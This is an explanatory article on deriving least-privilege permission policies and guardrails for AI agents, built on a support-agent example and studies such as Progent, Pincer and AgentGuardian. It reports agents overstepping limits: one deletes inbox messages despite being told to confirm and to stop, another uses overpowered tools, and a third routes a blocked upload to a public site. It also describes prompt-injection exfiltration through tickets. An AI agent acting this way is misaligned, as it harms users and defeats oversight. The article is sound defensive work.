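Suppose an attacker who writes a ticket could originally reach all eight high-risk permissions. The removals then reduce the blast radius from 8/8 (100%) to 4/8 (50%). The denominator, H, has to stay at the original eight for this comparison. If the analyst counted only the remaining high-risk permissions, the result would be 4/4, and the blast radius would still appear to be 100%.

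The 50% figure gives the refund permission the same weight as the permission to email any address, and it doesn't show that the agent can still send customer records out in messages. A planted instruction can no longer make the agent export the whole customer list in one call, but it can still make the agent look up customers one at a time and email their details to the attacker. Removing "email any address" too would lower the blast radius to 3/8, but the agent could still put the same details in its reply to the attacker's ticket. The agent needs permission to reply to tickets to do its main job, so the company has to limit what the agent may put in a reply and whose records it may open.

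## How can logs be turned into a tighter policy?

Removing unused permissions leaves the ones that the support agent uses, and some of those are broader than its work requires. The log can help to narrow them, but many different rules fit the same log. Suppose again that the largest of the agent's 62 refunds was $45. The company could choose any of these rules:

| Refund rule | Past refunds it would allow | Effect on later refunds |
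|---|---:|---|
| Only the orders and amounts in the log | 62 of 62 | Refuses practically all of them |
| Any order, up to $45 | 62 of 62 | Refuses the larger ones |
| Any order, under $100 | 62 of 62 | Allows everything the present policy allows |

All three rules fit the log perfectly, so the log alone can't show which is best. The rule that lists past orders overfits, meaning it copies past activity so closely that it fails on new activity. The company already has the $100 rule, so keeping it removes no excess permissions.

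A log never contains every legitimate request. Xu and Stoller (2014), in *Mining Attribute-Based Access Control Policies from Logs*, therefore let the policy grant some permissions that the log doesn't show. *The Next 700 Policy Miners* (2019) writes the trade-off as a penalty that an algorithm tries to make as small as possible:

penalty = λ₀ × (size of the policy) + L₁ + L₂

L₁ grows when the policy refuses a request that was authorised in the log, or grants one that was denied. L₂ grows when the policy grants too many requests that aren't in the log. Somebody has to choose the weights. Giving L₂ more weight favours rules like the list of past orders, and giving it less favours rules like the $100 limit.

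Three recent systems make this choice differently. IAM-PolicyRefiner keeps the existing policy's form and narrows only its values. AgentGuardian looks for similarities among past inputs, and Pincer queries a second language model about each new request.

### Narrowing an existing policy

*Automatically Reducing Privilege for Access Control Policies* describes IAM-PolicyRefiner, an Amazon tool that takes a policy and a log and returns a narrower policy. The new policy must be readable, sound and tight. It is readable if it has the same structure as the old policy and checks the same fields, so that a person can compare the two line by line. It is sound if it allows every request in the log and nothing that the old policy refused. It is tight if no other readable and sound policy allows less.

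The paper's example is an instructor, Emma, whose teaching assistants download students' work, grade it and upload the results. She doesn't know the folder names yet, so she grants broad permissions, holds a practice session and then uses the session's log to narrow the permissions.

| Purpose | Original rule | Requests in the log | Refined rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| List files | Any folder | fall/sub/h1 and fall/grade/t2 | Folders that start with fall/ |
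| Download | Any "Get" action on any class file | GetObject on files in fall/sub and fall/grade | GetObject in fall/ |
| Upload | Any "Put" action on any class file | PutObject on files in fall/grade | PutObject in fall/grade/ |
| Encrypt and decrypt | Any key action, with any key, from any internet address | Encrypt and Decrypt, with one key, from three addresses that start with 10.226 | The same two actions and key, from addresses that start with 10.226 |

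The tool first matches each logged request to the rule that allowed it. For each field in that rule, it then finds the narrowest pattern that covers all the logged values. For text, the default is the longest shared beginning, so "fall/sub/h1" and "fall/grade/t2" become "fall/\*", where the asterisk stands for any text. For a number with an upper limit, the new limit is the largest value in the log. In symbols:

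P\* = β(r₁) ⊔ β(r₂) ⊔ … ⊔ β(rₙ)

Here β(r) is the narrowest version of the policy that allows the request r. The symbol ⊔ combines two versions into the narrowest readable one that allows everything either of them allows. The order of the requests doesn't matter, so many processors can share the work. With 96 processors, tightening each policy in the researchers' tests took at most six seconds.

The refined policy avoids overfitting because its patterns also allow activity that isn't in the log. It replaces three internet addresses with a range of 65,536, and it lets the teaching assistants open files that students submit later. The teaching assistants can no longer overwrite students' submissions, which was one of Emma's worries. But they can still look at work from groups they aren't responsible for, which was her other worry, because the refined download rule covers the whole fall folder.

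The guarantee of tightness may not hold if two rules in the original policy overlap, because the tool may be able to narrow either one, leaving no single tightest result. This happened with two of the 11 roles tested, though their refined policies were still sound.

### Applying the method to the support agent

IAM-PolicyRefiner handles only Amazon's policies. The company could apply the same method to its gateway's rules, but it would have to choose the patterns carefully. For example, if all 35 of the agent's emails went to staff at one delivery company, the addresses would end the same way but begin differently, so the default pattern would leave the rule at "any address". The tool can look for shared endings instead, but somebody has to select that option.

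Numeric limits have the opposite problem, because the tightest limit is usually too tight. The method would set the refund limit at $45. If refunds in the next 60 days follow the same pattern as those in the log, and there are again 62 of them, the largest of all 124 is equally likely to fall in either period. There is therefore a 50% chance that the agent will need to issue at least one refund above the new limit. More generally, if the log contains n values and m more follow, the chance that at least one exceeds the old maximum is

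m / (n + m)

ignoring ties. A company that doesn't want to block ordinary refunds should set the limit somewhat above the largest one so far.

### How much history prevents overfitting?

The Amazon researchers tested their tool on 11 roles from four accounts that colleagues had volunteered. The logs covered three months of 2023 and contained roughly 65,000 to 322,000 requests per role. On average, the tool removed 76.46% of the allowed actions. The smallest reduction in the paper's table is from seven actions to four, and the largest from 235 to two. Part of the reduction reflects how broad the original policies were, because some roles used ready-made policies, which typically allow many actions on many resources.

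To check for overfitting, the researchers built each policy from only the first part of the log and measured how much of the whole log it allowed. For six roles, a policy built from the first 5% of requests allowed the whole log. Half the log was enough for all 11 roles. But one role's policy, built from the first 10% of the log, allowed only 62% of requests. That 62% includes the requests used to build the policy, which it allows by design. Of the remaining requests, it allowed about (62 − 10)/(100 − 10), or 58%.

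The researchers found that such failures occurred because the early part of these logs contained requests that created resources or wrote data. Requests to delete or move them came later, so a policy built from the early part didn't account for them. A policy built from a new agent's first week of logs could have the same problem, no matter how many tasks the agent completed that week.

The researchers conclude that policies generalise well when the logs cover more than two months. Their evidence comes from development accounts and can't show whether a policy would allow a yearly task like the support agent's January mailing. They also assume the logs contain no malicious requests.

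*Mining Attribute-based Access Control Policies* (2013) reported similar results after testing an algorithm on three sample policies, for a university, a healthcare organisation and project management. The error on the project-management policy was 0.11 with 10% of the data and zero with 35% or more. The other two policies had no error with any amount of data tested. The experiment measured how well the algorithm recovered a known policy, but an agent's activity may not follow any short set of rules, so these percentages are probably optimistic for agents.

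A company can also start from a list of unused permissions and add a rule that denies them. Unlike in an allow rule, overgeneralising in a deny rule makes the policy too strict. The Amazon researchers tested a version of their tool that writes deny rules on six roles. With the default text pattern, the new rule denied every request for all six, because the unused actions belonged to different services and their names had so little in common that the narrowest pattern covering them was "any action". When the researchers made the tool keep separate action names instead of merging them, the allowed actions fell by an average of 56.58%.

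### Learning inputs and tool order from traces

IAM-PolicyRefiner can narrow only the fields that a policy already checks. *AgentGuardian* (Abaev, Klimov and colleagues, 2026) instead builds new rules from an agent's traces. Users first run the agent on harmless tasks during a trial period while the software records every tool call.

AgentGuardian learns from the traces which tool may follow which. For example, one research agent lists the files in a folder, reads one or more of them and then searches the web. A call to read a file without first listing the folder would break the learned order.

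AgentGuardian then turns each call into 150 numbers that represent, among other things, the tool, its input, the result and the processing time. It groups calls with similar numbers and writes a rule for each group. The rule limits numeric values to the range seen in the traces, and limits text to patterns with shared beginnings and endings. Claude Sonnet 4.5 merges the draft patterns into a shorter set. Grouping log entries before writing rules is older than agents, and *An Automatic Attribute Based Access Control Policy Extraction from Access Logs* (2020) did this for ordinary computer systems.

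The final test for each tool call is:

allow = (the order is permitted) ∧ (R₁ ∨ R₂ ∨ … ∨ R_K)

The symbol ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or", and R₁ to R_K are the rules for the tool's K groups. So a call must come at a permitted point in the task and satisfy at least one of these rules.

Abaev and colleagues tested this on two applications: a knowledge assistant that researches topics and emails summaries, and an IT support assistant. For each, they learned the rules from 60 harmless tasks, then tested the rules on 40 other harmless tasks and 10 violations.

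| Result | Knowledge assistant | IT support | Both |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Violations missed | 0 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 2 of 20 |
| Harmless tasks blocked | 5 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 8 of 80 |
| Other harmless tasks that failed because the agent's model made an error | 4 of 40 | 2 of 40 | 6 of 80 |

Twenty violations are too few for a precise estimate. With two missed, the 95% interval for the true miss rate is about 1% to 32%. For the blocked tasks, the interval is about 4% to 19%.

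The researchers count the six model errors separately because the rules were right to flag them. In the knowledge assistant, for instance, the model had made up file names. A user would still have seen 14 of 80 harmless tasks fail (17.5%). Model errors rose from six to 37 when the researchers replaced GPT-4.1 with the smaller GPT-4o mini.

Four of the eight blocked tasks had unusually long inputs or processing times, even though the researchers had allowed values up to twice the learned limit. The formula for numeric limits gives a 40% chance that the largest of 100 values falls among the 40 test tasks instead of the 60 training tasks. The other four blocked tasks used the tools in a legitimate order that didn't appear in the training tasks.

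The violations may also have been easier to catch than real attacks. The two examples printed for the knowledge assistant have invalid email addresses, such as one with two @ signs. In harmless tasks, the assistant sent summaries to addresses at several domains, including Gmail, so the learned pattern probably has to accept most valid addresses, including an attacker's. The printed examples don't test whether the pattern would block sending data to an attacker's address, which is the first danger the researchers describe.

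### Checking one of the learned rules

Abaev and colleagues print a rule that AgentGuardian learned for reading files:

`\./(Cars/[^\s]*|AI/ai\-[^\s]*\-2025|[^\s]*)\.txt`

The vertical bars separate three alternatives, and `[^\s]*` means any run of characters without spaces. The last alternative is `[^\s]*` on its own, which accepts everything the other two accept and much more. The rule is therefore looser than intended. According to the caption, it limits the agent to text files in the Cars and AI folders, and in the AI folder to files whose names start with "ai" and end with "-2025".

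| Path | According to the caption | Under the printed rule |
|---|---|---|
| ./Cars/engines.txt | Allowed | Allowed |
| ./AI/ai-agents-2025.txt | Allowed | Allowed |
| ./AI/notes.txt | Refused | Allowed |
| ./HR/salaries.txt | Refused | Allowed |
| ./../passwords.txt | Refused | Allowed |
| ./Cars/new models.txt | Allowed | Refused |

The two dots in the fifth path mean "the folder above", so this rule wouldn't even keep the agent inside its own folder. The rule allows any text file whose path starts with "./" and has no spaces.

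Replaying harmless tasks wouldn't have revealed the mistake, because a rule that is too loose allows all of them. The reviewer also needs examples that the policy should refuse. *ActGov* (2026) uses both kinds. A language model drafts rules from the tools' specifications, harmless traces show which rules are too strict, and attacks that got through show which conditions are missing. The drafts then go through formal checks, and an administrator must confirm them. *VEPA* (2026) also has a language model propose rules, and it replays past cases to check that fixing a new failure doesn't break something that already worked.

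The mistake also shows that the two methods respond differently to more data. With IAM-PolicyRefiner, a longer log can only widen the policy or leave it unchanged, because the policy has to allow every logged request. AgentGuardian's patterns became stricter as tasks were added. For a tool that writes files, the pattern from 10 tasks accepted any text, while the pattern from 60 was much narrower. Abaev and colleagues see this as an improvement, and it probably is, but a company with few traces may get a rule that restricts nothing.

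Leaving the entire job to a language model works even worse. *Generation of Human Comprehensible Access Control Policies from Audit Logs* (2026) gave a model raw logs and asked it for rules, but this scaled badly. Compressing the logs helped only up to about 700 entries, far fewer than the smallest log in Amazon's test. The best version used an ordinary algorithm to find the rules, and the model wrote the code to read each log format and summarised the finished rules in plain language.

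### Judging each new request

No fixed rule fits every request. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) first compares an agent's actions with known legitimate traces. A language model then judges the unclear cases by comparing the action with the user's request. Pincer relies on such judgements for every file.

*Pincer* (Rathee, Stepanov and colleagues, 2026) starts from a log of what the user asked for and which files the agent then opened. An entry might pair "Summarize my tax documents" with two files in the tax folder. On a new task, the agent can see file names but must request access to each file it wants to open. A second language model, which the paper calls a digital twin, decides whether the user's task requires the file. If it approves the request, the operating system lets the agent open the file until the task ends.

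An attacker could try to mislead the second model with a file's name. For example, someone could add "taxreturn2025-corrected.txt" to a shared programming project, so that it looks like a misplaced tax return when the user next asks about taxes. Pincer therefore replaces each part of every path with a random-looking code before the model evaluates the request. The tax folder always gets the same code, so the model can check whether a file is in the same folder as those from earlier tax tasks, but it can't read the misleading name.

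The model makes three separate decisions about each file, called votes:

- Vote 1 uses the user's own requests, the coded record of past access and the coded path of the file.
- Vote 2 adds the file's contents, the agent's stated reason and its earlier requests in the session. This makes it possible to enforce a rule such as "no files that contain passwords".
- Vote 3 uses the same information as vote 1, plus a list of suitable files that the model drafted when the task began. It is meant to stop the agent's work from gradually expanding beyond the original task.

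The agent gets the file only if all three votes are in favour, so nothing written in a file can override a refusal in vote 1. But vote 1 is a language model's opinion and may be wrong. The record of past access also includes files that nobody specifically approved. If an agent once opened a file it didn't need, that access can count in favour of opening similar files later.

### How well did Pincer work?

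Rathee and colleagues tested Pincer on two invented users, a software developer and a lawyer. Claude models generated the users' files, their past requests (40 for the developer and 60 for the lawyer) and the test cases (138 attacks and 161 legitimate tasks across both users). The table counts only cases in which the agent asked for the file in question.

| Who or what decides | Developer: attacks that got the file | Developer: legitimate requests granted | Lawyer: attacks that got the file | Lawyer: legitimate requests granted |
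|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A model without the user's history | 48.9% | 98.1% | 30.9% | 93.7% |
| A model with the history, unprotected | 61.9% | 98.1% | 32.6% | 96.2% |
| A fixed list written when the task begins | 63.5% | 91.3% | 16.0% | 98.1% |
| Pincer | 28.4% | 89.7% | 8.1% | 90.9% |

The model with unprotected history let through more attacks than the one without history, though the difference for the lawyer is small. The model with history also kept notes that an attacker could influence. Pincer's advantage probably comes as much from how it separates and disguises information as from the log.

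Pincer refused about one legitimate request in ten, and more than a quarter of the attacks on the developer still succeeded. The tests for the two users also used different language models, so the table can't show whether developers are harder to protect than lawyers. The test cases came from the same process as the histories, and real users may be less consistent.

Pincer also uses many tokens (the units of text that models process). The simpler methods used about two to five times as many tokens as an agent with no protection, and Pincer used another two to three times as many on top of that. If those figures multiply, Pincer uses 4 to 15 times as many tokens as the unprotected agent. The researchers expect to reduce this, for example by letting the agent ask for several files at once. So far, Pincer controls access only to files.

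### Choosing between the three

| | IAM-PolicyRefiner | AgentGuardian | Pincer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result | A narrower version of the existing policy | New rules for each tool, and a permitted order | A separate decision for each file and task |
| Guarantee | Allows every logged request and nothing the old policy refused | None for the learned rules | Untrusted text can't overturn a refusal in vote 1 |
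| Can a person review it in advance? | Yes, line by line | Yes, but the patterns are easy to misread | Only partly, because the model decides during the task |
| Data in the tests | At least 65,000 requests per role | 60 tasks per application | 40 or 60 past requests per user |
| Unseen task | Allowed if it fits the narrowed patterns | Allowed if its inputs and tool order fit | Judged when the agent asks |

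The amounts of data aren't directly comparable, since one task can produce many requests. These are also only the amounts the researchers used, and half of Amazon's roles needed far less.

For an agent with an existing policy and steady work, IAM-PolicyRefiner's method is the safest choice because its result can't grant anything new and a reviewer can see every change. AgentGuardian's method makes more sense when the danger comes from the inputs or the order of calls, as long as someone tests each pattern against inputs it should refuse. Pincer suits a personal agent whose tasks vary too much for fixed rules.

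Pincer would be a poor fit for the support agent. It treats the user's requests as trustworthy, but the support agent's requests come from tickets, so an attacker's instructions would reach vote 1 as if the user had written them.

### A rule that none of the methods would find

The support agent most needs a rule about whose records it may open. Suppose it read a customer record in 780 tasks, and in 771 of them the record belonged to the customer who wrote the ticket. A sensible rule would limit the agent to that customer's record, but none of the three methods would produce this rule.

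IAM-PolicyRefiner would look for a shared beginning among hundreds of customer numbers, find none, and leave the rule at "any customer". AgentGuardian would probably produce a rule that a customer number must have four digits, which is true of every customer's number. Both methods describe the values themselves, but the company needs a rule about how the record relates to the ticket. Amazon's policy language can express some relationships, such as giving each user access to a folder with their own name. IAM-PolicyRefiner leaves such conditions unchanged when a policy already has them, but it doesn't create new ones.

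A person therefore has to propose the rule, and can then test it against the log. The new rule would have refused nine of the 780 tasks, few enough for someone to read each trace. If six of those tasks involved customers with a second account, the company could extend the rule to allow linked accounts. If the agent had opened a stranger's record by mistake in the other three, it would have been correct to refuse them.

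## Which guardrail fits which finding, and how is it introduced safely?

A rule that lets the support agent open only the ticket author's record is a guardrail, meaning an enforced limit on what an agent can do. Removing a permission is also a guardrail, and so is requiring a person's approval. The best choice depends on what the analysis found:

| Finding | Guardrail | Support agent's case |
|---|---|---|
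| The permission is unused and dangerous | Remove it | Export all customers |
| The agent needs the action, but only for a narrow range of inputs | Limit the inputs | Email the address on the ticket |
| The action is rare, and costly or hard to undo | Require approval | Delete a customer record |
| Each task needs a different part of a broad permission | Grant access for one task | Open the ticket author's record |
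| Two permissions can leak private data when used together | Block the combination | Read one customer's record, then write to another customer |

Removing a permission is the most reliable of these guardrails, because nobody has to write a condition correctly or pay attention later. A company that has ranked its permissions by risk can work down the list, removing what it can and narrowing the rest. Requiring approval suits only a small number of actions, because someone has to review each request.

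### Why an instruction is not a guardrail

The company could tell the agent in its prompt never to email strangers. Instructions like this can help, as they did in Parkinson and colleagues' tests. But one model told to prefer the least powerful tool still used more powerful ones in more than half the scenarios, because nothing stopped it.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent started deleting messages from her real inbox anyway, and didn't stop when she told it to.

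Tests on τ²-bench, a customer-service simulation, show how often this happens. The benchmark gives each agent a written company policy. In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) turned the enforceable parts of three such policies into 45 formal rules and tested five Qwen models, the largest with 27 billion parameters. Without enforcement, the agents made at least 33 rule-breaking calls that changed something. When a separate program checked every call against the rules, no forbidden call went through. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) reports that a similar program blocked at least one call in 68 of 600 airline trials and 131 of 1,368 retail trials, about one in ten overall.

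The check therefore has to run outside the model, for example in the gateway. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026), a survey of 21 proposed permission systems and five commercial agents, classifies a system that relies on "best-effort compliance from the agent" as having no enforcement.

### How Progent expresses limits

Progent, one of the systems that Luo and colleagues compared with *PRISM*, checks each tool call against written rules. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, give each rule an effect (allow or forbid), a tool, conditions on the tool's inputs, and a fallback for blocked calls. The conditions can compare numbers, look for a value in a list or match a text pattern. For ticket 5107, written by customer 3391, the rules might include these:

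| Effect | Tool | Condition | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | read_customer_record | customer = 3391 | – |
| Allow | issue_refund | order is 8640 or 8812, and amount < $100 | – |
| Forbid | issue_refund | order is 8640 or 8812, and amount ≥ $100 | Ask a person |
| Allow | send_email | recipient = the address on ticket 5107 | – |

Progent checks the forbid rules first, then the allow rules, and blocks any call that matches neither. The agent therefore can't refund another customer's order, even though no rule mentions that order. When a call is blocked, a fallback can stop the agent, ask a person to decide, or return an error message that explains the refusal. For the support agent, that person has to be an employee, not the customer who wrote the ticket.

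The conditions compare inputs with fixed values, so the company can't write one permanent rule about "the customer who wrote the ticket". The company's software would have to fill in that customer's number, orders and address when each task begins.

Progent can also have a language model write the policy from the user's request and update it during the task. If A(P) is the set of tool calls that policy P allows, Progent automatically accepts a new policy P′ only when

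A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

A policy update needs approval only if it allows something the old policy blocked. The company can leave that approval to a person or to a preset rule. In Shi and colleagues' tests, only 6% of updates needed it.

The tests used two sets of simulated prompt-injection attacks, AgentDojo and ASB. On AgentDojo, 39.9% of attacks succeeded without Progent and only 1.0% with it. On ASB, the success rate was 70.3% without Progent and 3.9% with it. The agents completed about as many ordinary tasks with Progent as without it. In both tests, Progent approved every expansion automatically to imitate a careless user. When a person reviewed the policies on AgentDojo, no attack succeeded.

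The results depend heavily on the rules. In *PRISM*'s tests, agents under hand-written Progent policies still took a high-risk action in 20.5% of attacks. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that writing such policies by hand is error-prone, and that Progent doesn't address attacks on what the agent writes. For the support agent, having a model write the policies would be as risky as using Pincer, because Shi and colleagues also assume that the user's request is harmless.

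### Granting permissions for one task

An agent whose tasks vary widely may need many permissions over a month but only a few at a time. In *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, Noyan (2026) tested a system that chooses permissions separately for each task. The test used 600 invented tasks from six departments of a fictional company, each labelled with the permissions it needed out of a possible 15.

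In this system, each department has a fixed list of permissions that its agents may hold. A small language model, trained on 500 of the tasks, predicts from the task description which permissions the task needs. A set of rules then removes one permission from certain dangerous pairs, such as reading a database and sending web requests.

To measure exposure, Noyan gave each permission a weight of 3, 2 or 1 according to its risk. All 15 add up to 31. The table shows how much of that weight the system removed, on average, in the 100 remaining tasks:

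| Source of the limits | Weighted exposure removed | Tasks denied a permission they needed |
|---|---:|---:|
| Department list | 27.9% | 2% |
| Model's prediction | 84.2% | 21% |
| Both | 84.4% | 23% |
| Both, plus banned pairs | 84.4% | 23% |

The figures in the middle column rise when any permission is removed, even a needed one, so a system that granted nothing would score 100%. The baseline is also an agent with all 15 permissions, but many companies already limit access by department. For them, the more relevant figure is 78.3%, the share of the remaining exposure that the model's predictions removed.

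Before the test, Noyan decided that a system ready for use should deny a needed permission in fewer than 10% of tasks and reach a precision of at least 0.90. No setting met both conditions. Claude Haiku 4.5, a larger general-purpose model, denied needed permissions in 11% of tasks but granted unneeded ones in 42%. The small model granted unneeded permissions in 23% of tasks at the same setting.

If the support agent had the same 23% failure rate, somebody would have to grant a missing permission for about 230 of its 1,000 tasks, or almost four a day. Noyan also warns that the model will grant too much if an attacker has altered the task description. The company can avoid both problems by using the ticket's verified author, instead of its text, to decide which record the agent may open. All of Noyan's tasks were legitimate, so the study doesn't show how many attacks the system would stop.

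### Blocking dangerous combinations

The banned pairs removed nothing in the main test because the model's predictions never contained one. Noyan also tested the pairs with the department lists alone, as if the model had failed. In that test, the pairs reduced the weighted exposure of three departments by 11.5% to 13.6%, but blocked 57 legitimate tasks, including 31% of the data department's legitimate tasks.

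In 56 of the 57 blocked tasks, the agent didn't need both actions in the pair. The department list contained both, so the rule removed one before the task began. It would be better to block the second action only after the agent has taken the first. Noyan recommends this but didn't test it.

Rules of this kind have to refer to earlier events, as Sankar and colleagues' rules can. For example, one of their conditions can require the agent to read an order before changing it, and another can require it to make a change only once. A check that looks at each call separately can't enforce either condition. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) notes that the information needed to judge an action may not be in the action itself, which is also a problem for people who approve actions one at a time.

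The support agent couldn't do its job if it were banned from reading a customer record and replying to a ticket in the same task. It read a record in 780 of its 1,000 tasks and replied in 940, so it must have done both in at least 720. The rule has to check whose record the agent read and allow the reply only if it goes to that customer.

### How carefully do people review requests?

Approval works only if the approver pays attention. Approval fatigue is the tendency to approve requests without examining them after seeing too many.

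Users of Claude Code, a programming agent, approve 97% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most requests are probably safe, so the figure alone doesn't prove that users are careless. But they reject 39% of the agent's plans, which suggests that they examine plans more closely than single commands.

Anthropic also ran a more direct test with 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through each session, it replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers, or 13.6%, blocked it. The share who blocked it was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful. Anthropic was also making the case for its automatic reviewer, a model that blocked 89% of the same commands.

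People did better than Anthropic's testers in Yan's experiment, where 113 participants without software backgrounds supervised a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying $12 travel insurance. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these seven. They may have done better because they saw only 18 requests, all in plain language.

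Another group in Yan's experiment first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four types of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. Overall, they blocked only about 40% of unrequested actions. A policy screen doesn't help much if people mostly choose "ask", which postpones the decision.

Poorly worded approval requests make the problem worse. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that weak user review contributed to 105. In 80 reports the actions were approved automatically, and in 31 the request didn't explain what would happen. For example, a request to run a script may look routine even though the script deletes files.

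Some companies try to reduce the number of permission requests by predicting users' answers. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, used the decisions of 205 people to build a model that predicted whether a user would share data with an agent. It was right 85.1% of the time, but an error rate of about one in seven is too high for automatically approving requests to delete records or move money.

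### Which refunds should need approval?

Earlier examples assumed that a rule already blocked refunds of $100 or more. Suppose instead that the company has no such rule, and that 60 of the 62 refunds were under $80 and the other two were over $100. The company could require approval for every refund or only for those above $100:

| Approval rule | Reviews in 60 days | Refunds nobody reviews |
|---|---:|---:|
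| Every refund | 62 | 0 |
| Refunds above $100 | 2 | 60 |

A limit of $80 would also have produced two reviews, but $100 allows for ordinary refunds slightly larger than any in the log. Reviewing all 62 refunds would give employees about one request a day from this agent, but a company with 50 such agents would have more than 50 a day, nearly all of them routine. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites Microsoft's similar argument that people should review only higher-impact or uncertain actions.

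The approval request should show the customer, the order, the amount and any earlier refunds, so the employee doesn't have to look them up. An approval should cover only the exact call the employee saw. Otherwise, an agent could get approval for a $120 refund and then issue one for $1,200. Sankar and colleagues tie each confirmation to one proposed action and let the agent use it only once.

Someone also has to decide what happens when a call needs approval and no employee is available. In unattended runs, Claude Code denies such calls unless the developer has set a rule that allows them, according to Anthropic's *permission modes*. *Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents* (2026) describes software that pauses the agent until somebody responds. Pausing is the better choice for the support agent because a refund can wait until morning.

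### Taking permissions back

When a user clicks "always allow", they create a lasting permission that somebody may later need to withdraw. Michael and Roesner found that only six of the 21 proposed systems clearly let users change or revoke permissions. Two of those six allowed it only between sessions.

Commercial agents were better in this respect but had other problems. In tests in May and June 2026, the researchers gave Claude Cowork access to a folder and could find no setting to withdraw that access from the session. They would have had to use the operating system's controls or uninstall the app. They also set the Claude chatbot to "Needs approval", but it sometimes acted without asking, for example by creating an email draft. These products change quickly, but the tests show why a company should test an approval setting before relying on it.

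### Replaying the log under the new policy

Before introducing a new policy, the company can replay the log, which means checking each recorded call against the new rules without running the agent. This is quick and can't harm anyone. Suppose that all 35 of the support agent's emails went to the address on the ticket, and that the company allows the six tasks involving a customer's second account. The replay would then give these results:

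| Change | Tasks affected |
|---|---:|
| Remove four unused permissions | 0 |
| Remove "query database" | 150 |
| Open only the ticket author's records, including linked accounts | 3 |
| Email only the address on the ticket | 0 |
| Require approval for refunds above $100 | 2 |

The replay shows which calls the new policy would refuse, but not what the agent would do next. For example, in one trace the agent might have queried the database, found a delivery date and sent it to the customer. If the new policy refused that query, the agent would have received an error instead of the date, so the steps recorded after the query don't show how it would have responded.

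The agent might then find the date in the customer's record, repeat the same query, give up or invent a date. The sandbox test described earlier suggests that it would usually recover, which the log alone could not have shown. *agent-risk* (2026) cites a formal result showing that runs recorded without a blocking check don't necessarily reveal how safe the agent would be with one.

### What agents do after a denial

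Agents often complete a task even after a blocked call. In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, they did so in 52 of the 68 airline trials with a blocked call and 108 of the 131 such retail trials. Counting every blocked call as a failed task would therefore overstate the number of failures.

The error message an agent gets when an action is blocked can affect whether it corrects the action. Sankar and colleagues compared a plain refusal with one that named the broken rule and gave a hint, such as asking the customer to confirm. Agents corrected 48 blocked actions with hints, up from 34 with plain refusals. Overall task success was 72.7% without enforcement, 68.9% with plain refusals and 70.9% with hints. The hints helped four of the five models, but the largest did worse with them.

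When blocked, some agents try another approach, which can be riskier. One person interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) refused several requests, and the agent continued another way. The person couldn't tell whether it was still within the limit they had meant to set. Anthropic describes a more dangerous case in which an upload to an internal drive failed and Claude tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead. The automatic reviewer blocked that attempt.

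The company should therefore give the agent a safe way to continue. *AC4A* (2026) treats denials as a normal part of an agent's work and lets the agent ask the user for permission or suggest another approach. The error message could tell the support agent to pass the ticket to an employee. A person should also step in after repeated denials. Claude Code's automatic mode, for example, returns to manual approval after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session.

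### From record-only mode to enforcement

After the replay, the company can run the new policy in record-only mode. The gateway checks each live call against both policies, enforces the old one and records what the new one would have done. This tests the new rules on tickets that arrived after they were written. It has the same weakness as replay, because the new policy never actually denies the agent a call.

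Record-only mode also leaves the excess permissions in place, so the company should remove "export all customers" and "create API key" right away. They are the most dangerous permissions, and no recorded task used them. The company can use record-only mode for rules that narrow permissions the agent uses.

At its current pace, the support agent handles about 233 tasks in two weeks. If the new rules would have wrongly refused none of them, the rule of three puts the true rate of wrong refusals below about 1.3%. The company can then enforce the policy on a small share of the work. It would start with a few agents if it had many, but with only one support agent, it could run a second copy under the new policy and send it one ticket in ten, chosen at random.

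If nothing goes badly wrong in the first week, the company can send half the tickets to each copy for 30 days, which gives about 250 tasks under each policy. If about 94% succeed, the margin of error on the difference is about four percentage points, so the comparison would reveal a serious problem but could miss a small one. Employees should also read the trace of every denied call to find out whether the rule was wrong, the agent made a mistake or somebody tried to attack it.

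The company has to watch both denials and task success, because a guardrail that blocks attacks can also stop agents from doing ordinary work. Sankar and colleagues tested a policy that let agents read data but not change anything. It cut the success rate of direct attacks from 57.9% to 5.9%, but it also cut the share of ordinary tasks the agents completed from 53.1% to 12.5%.

If the new policy blocks important work, an employee must be able to restore access within minutes. The company should keep the previous policy ready and decide in advance who may restore it. Restoring one permission for one task, with an automatic end time, is usually safer than restoring the whole old policy. The agent must not be able to restore its own access, because an attacker could use a ticket to make it do so.

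The company reviews the new logs after another 60 to 90 days, or sooner if it changes the agent's model or tools. This review should include the restored permissions, because a temporary exception that nobody removes becomes another excess permission.

### The support agent's new policy

The support agent's 12 permissions would end up like this:

| Permission | New rule |
|---|---|
| Read ticket, reply to ticket | Keep; replies go only to the ticket's author |
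| Read customer record, read billing history | Only for the ticket's author, including linked accounts |
| Query database | Remove |
| Issue refund | Only for the author's orders; approval above $100, or for a second refund on an order |
| Email any address | Only the address on the ticket |
| Delete customer record | Approval every time |
| Edit customer record | Remove; restore for the January mailing, with approval |
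| Write to database, create API key, export all customers | Remove |

Approving deletions will take little time if erasure requests arrive about twice a year. Approving record changes is more work, because the January mailing could bring 300 corrections in two weeks, or about 21 a day. If employees start approving them without looking, the company could let the agent change postal addresses without approval but still require it for email addresses, because an attacker could take over an account by changing its email address.

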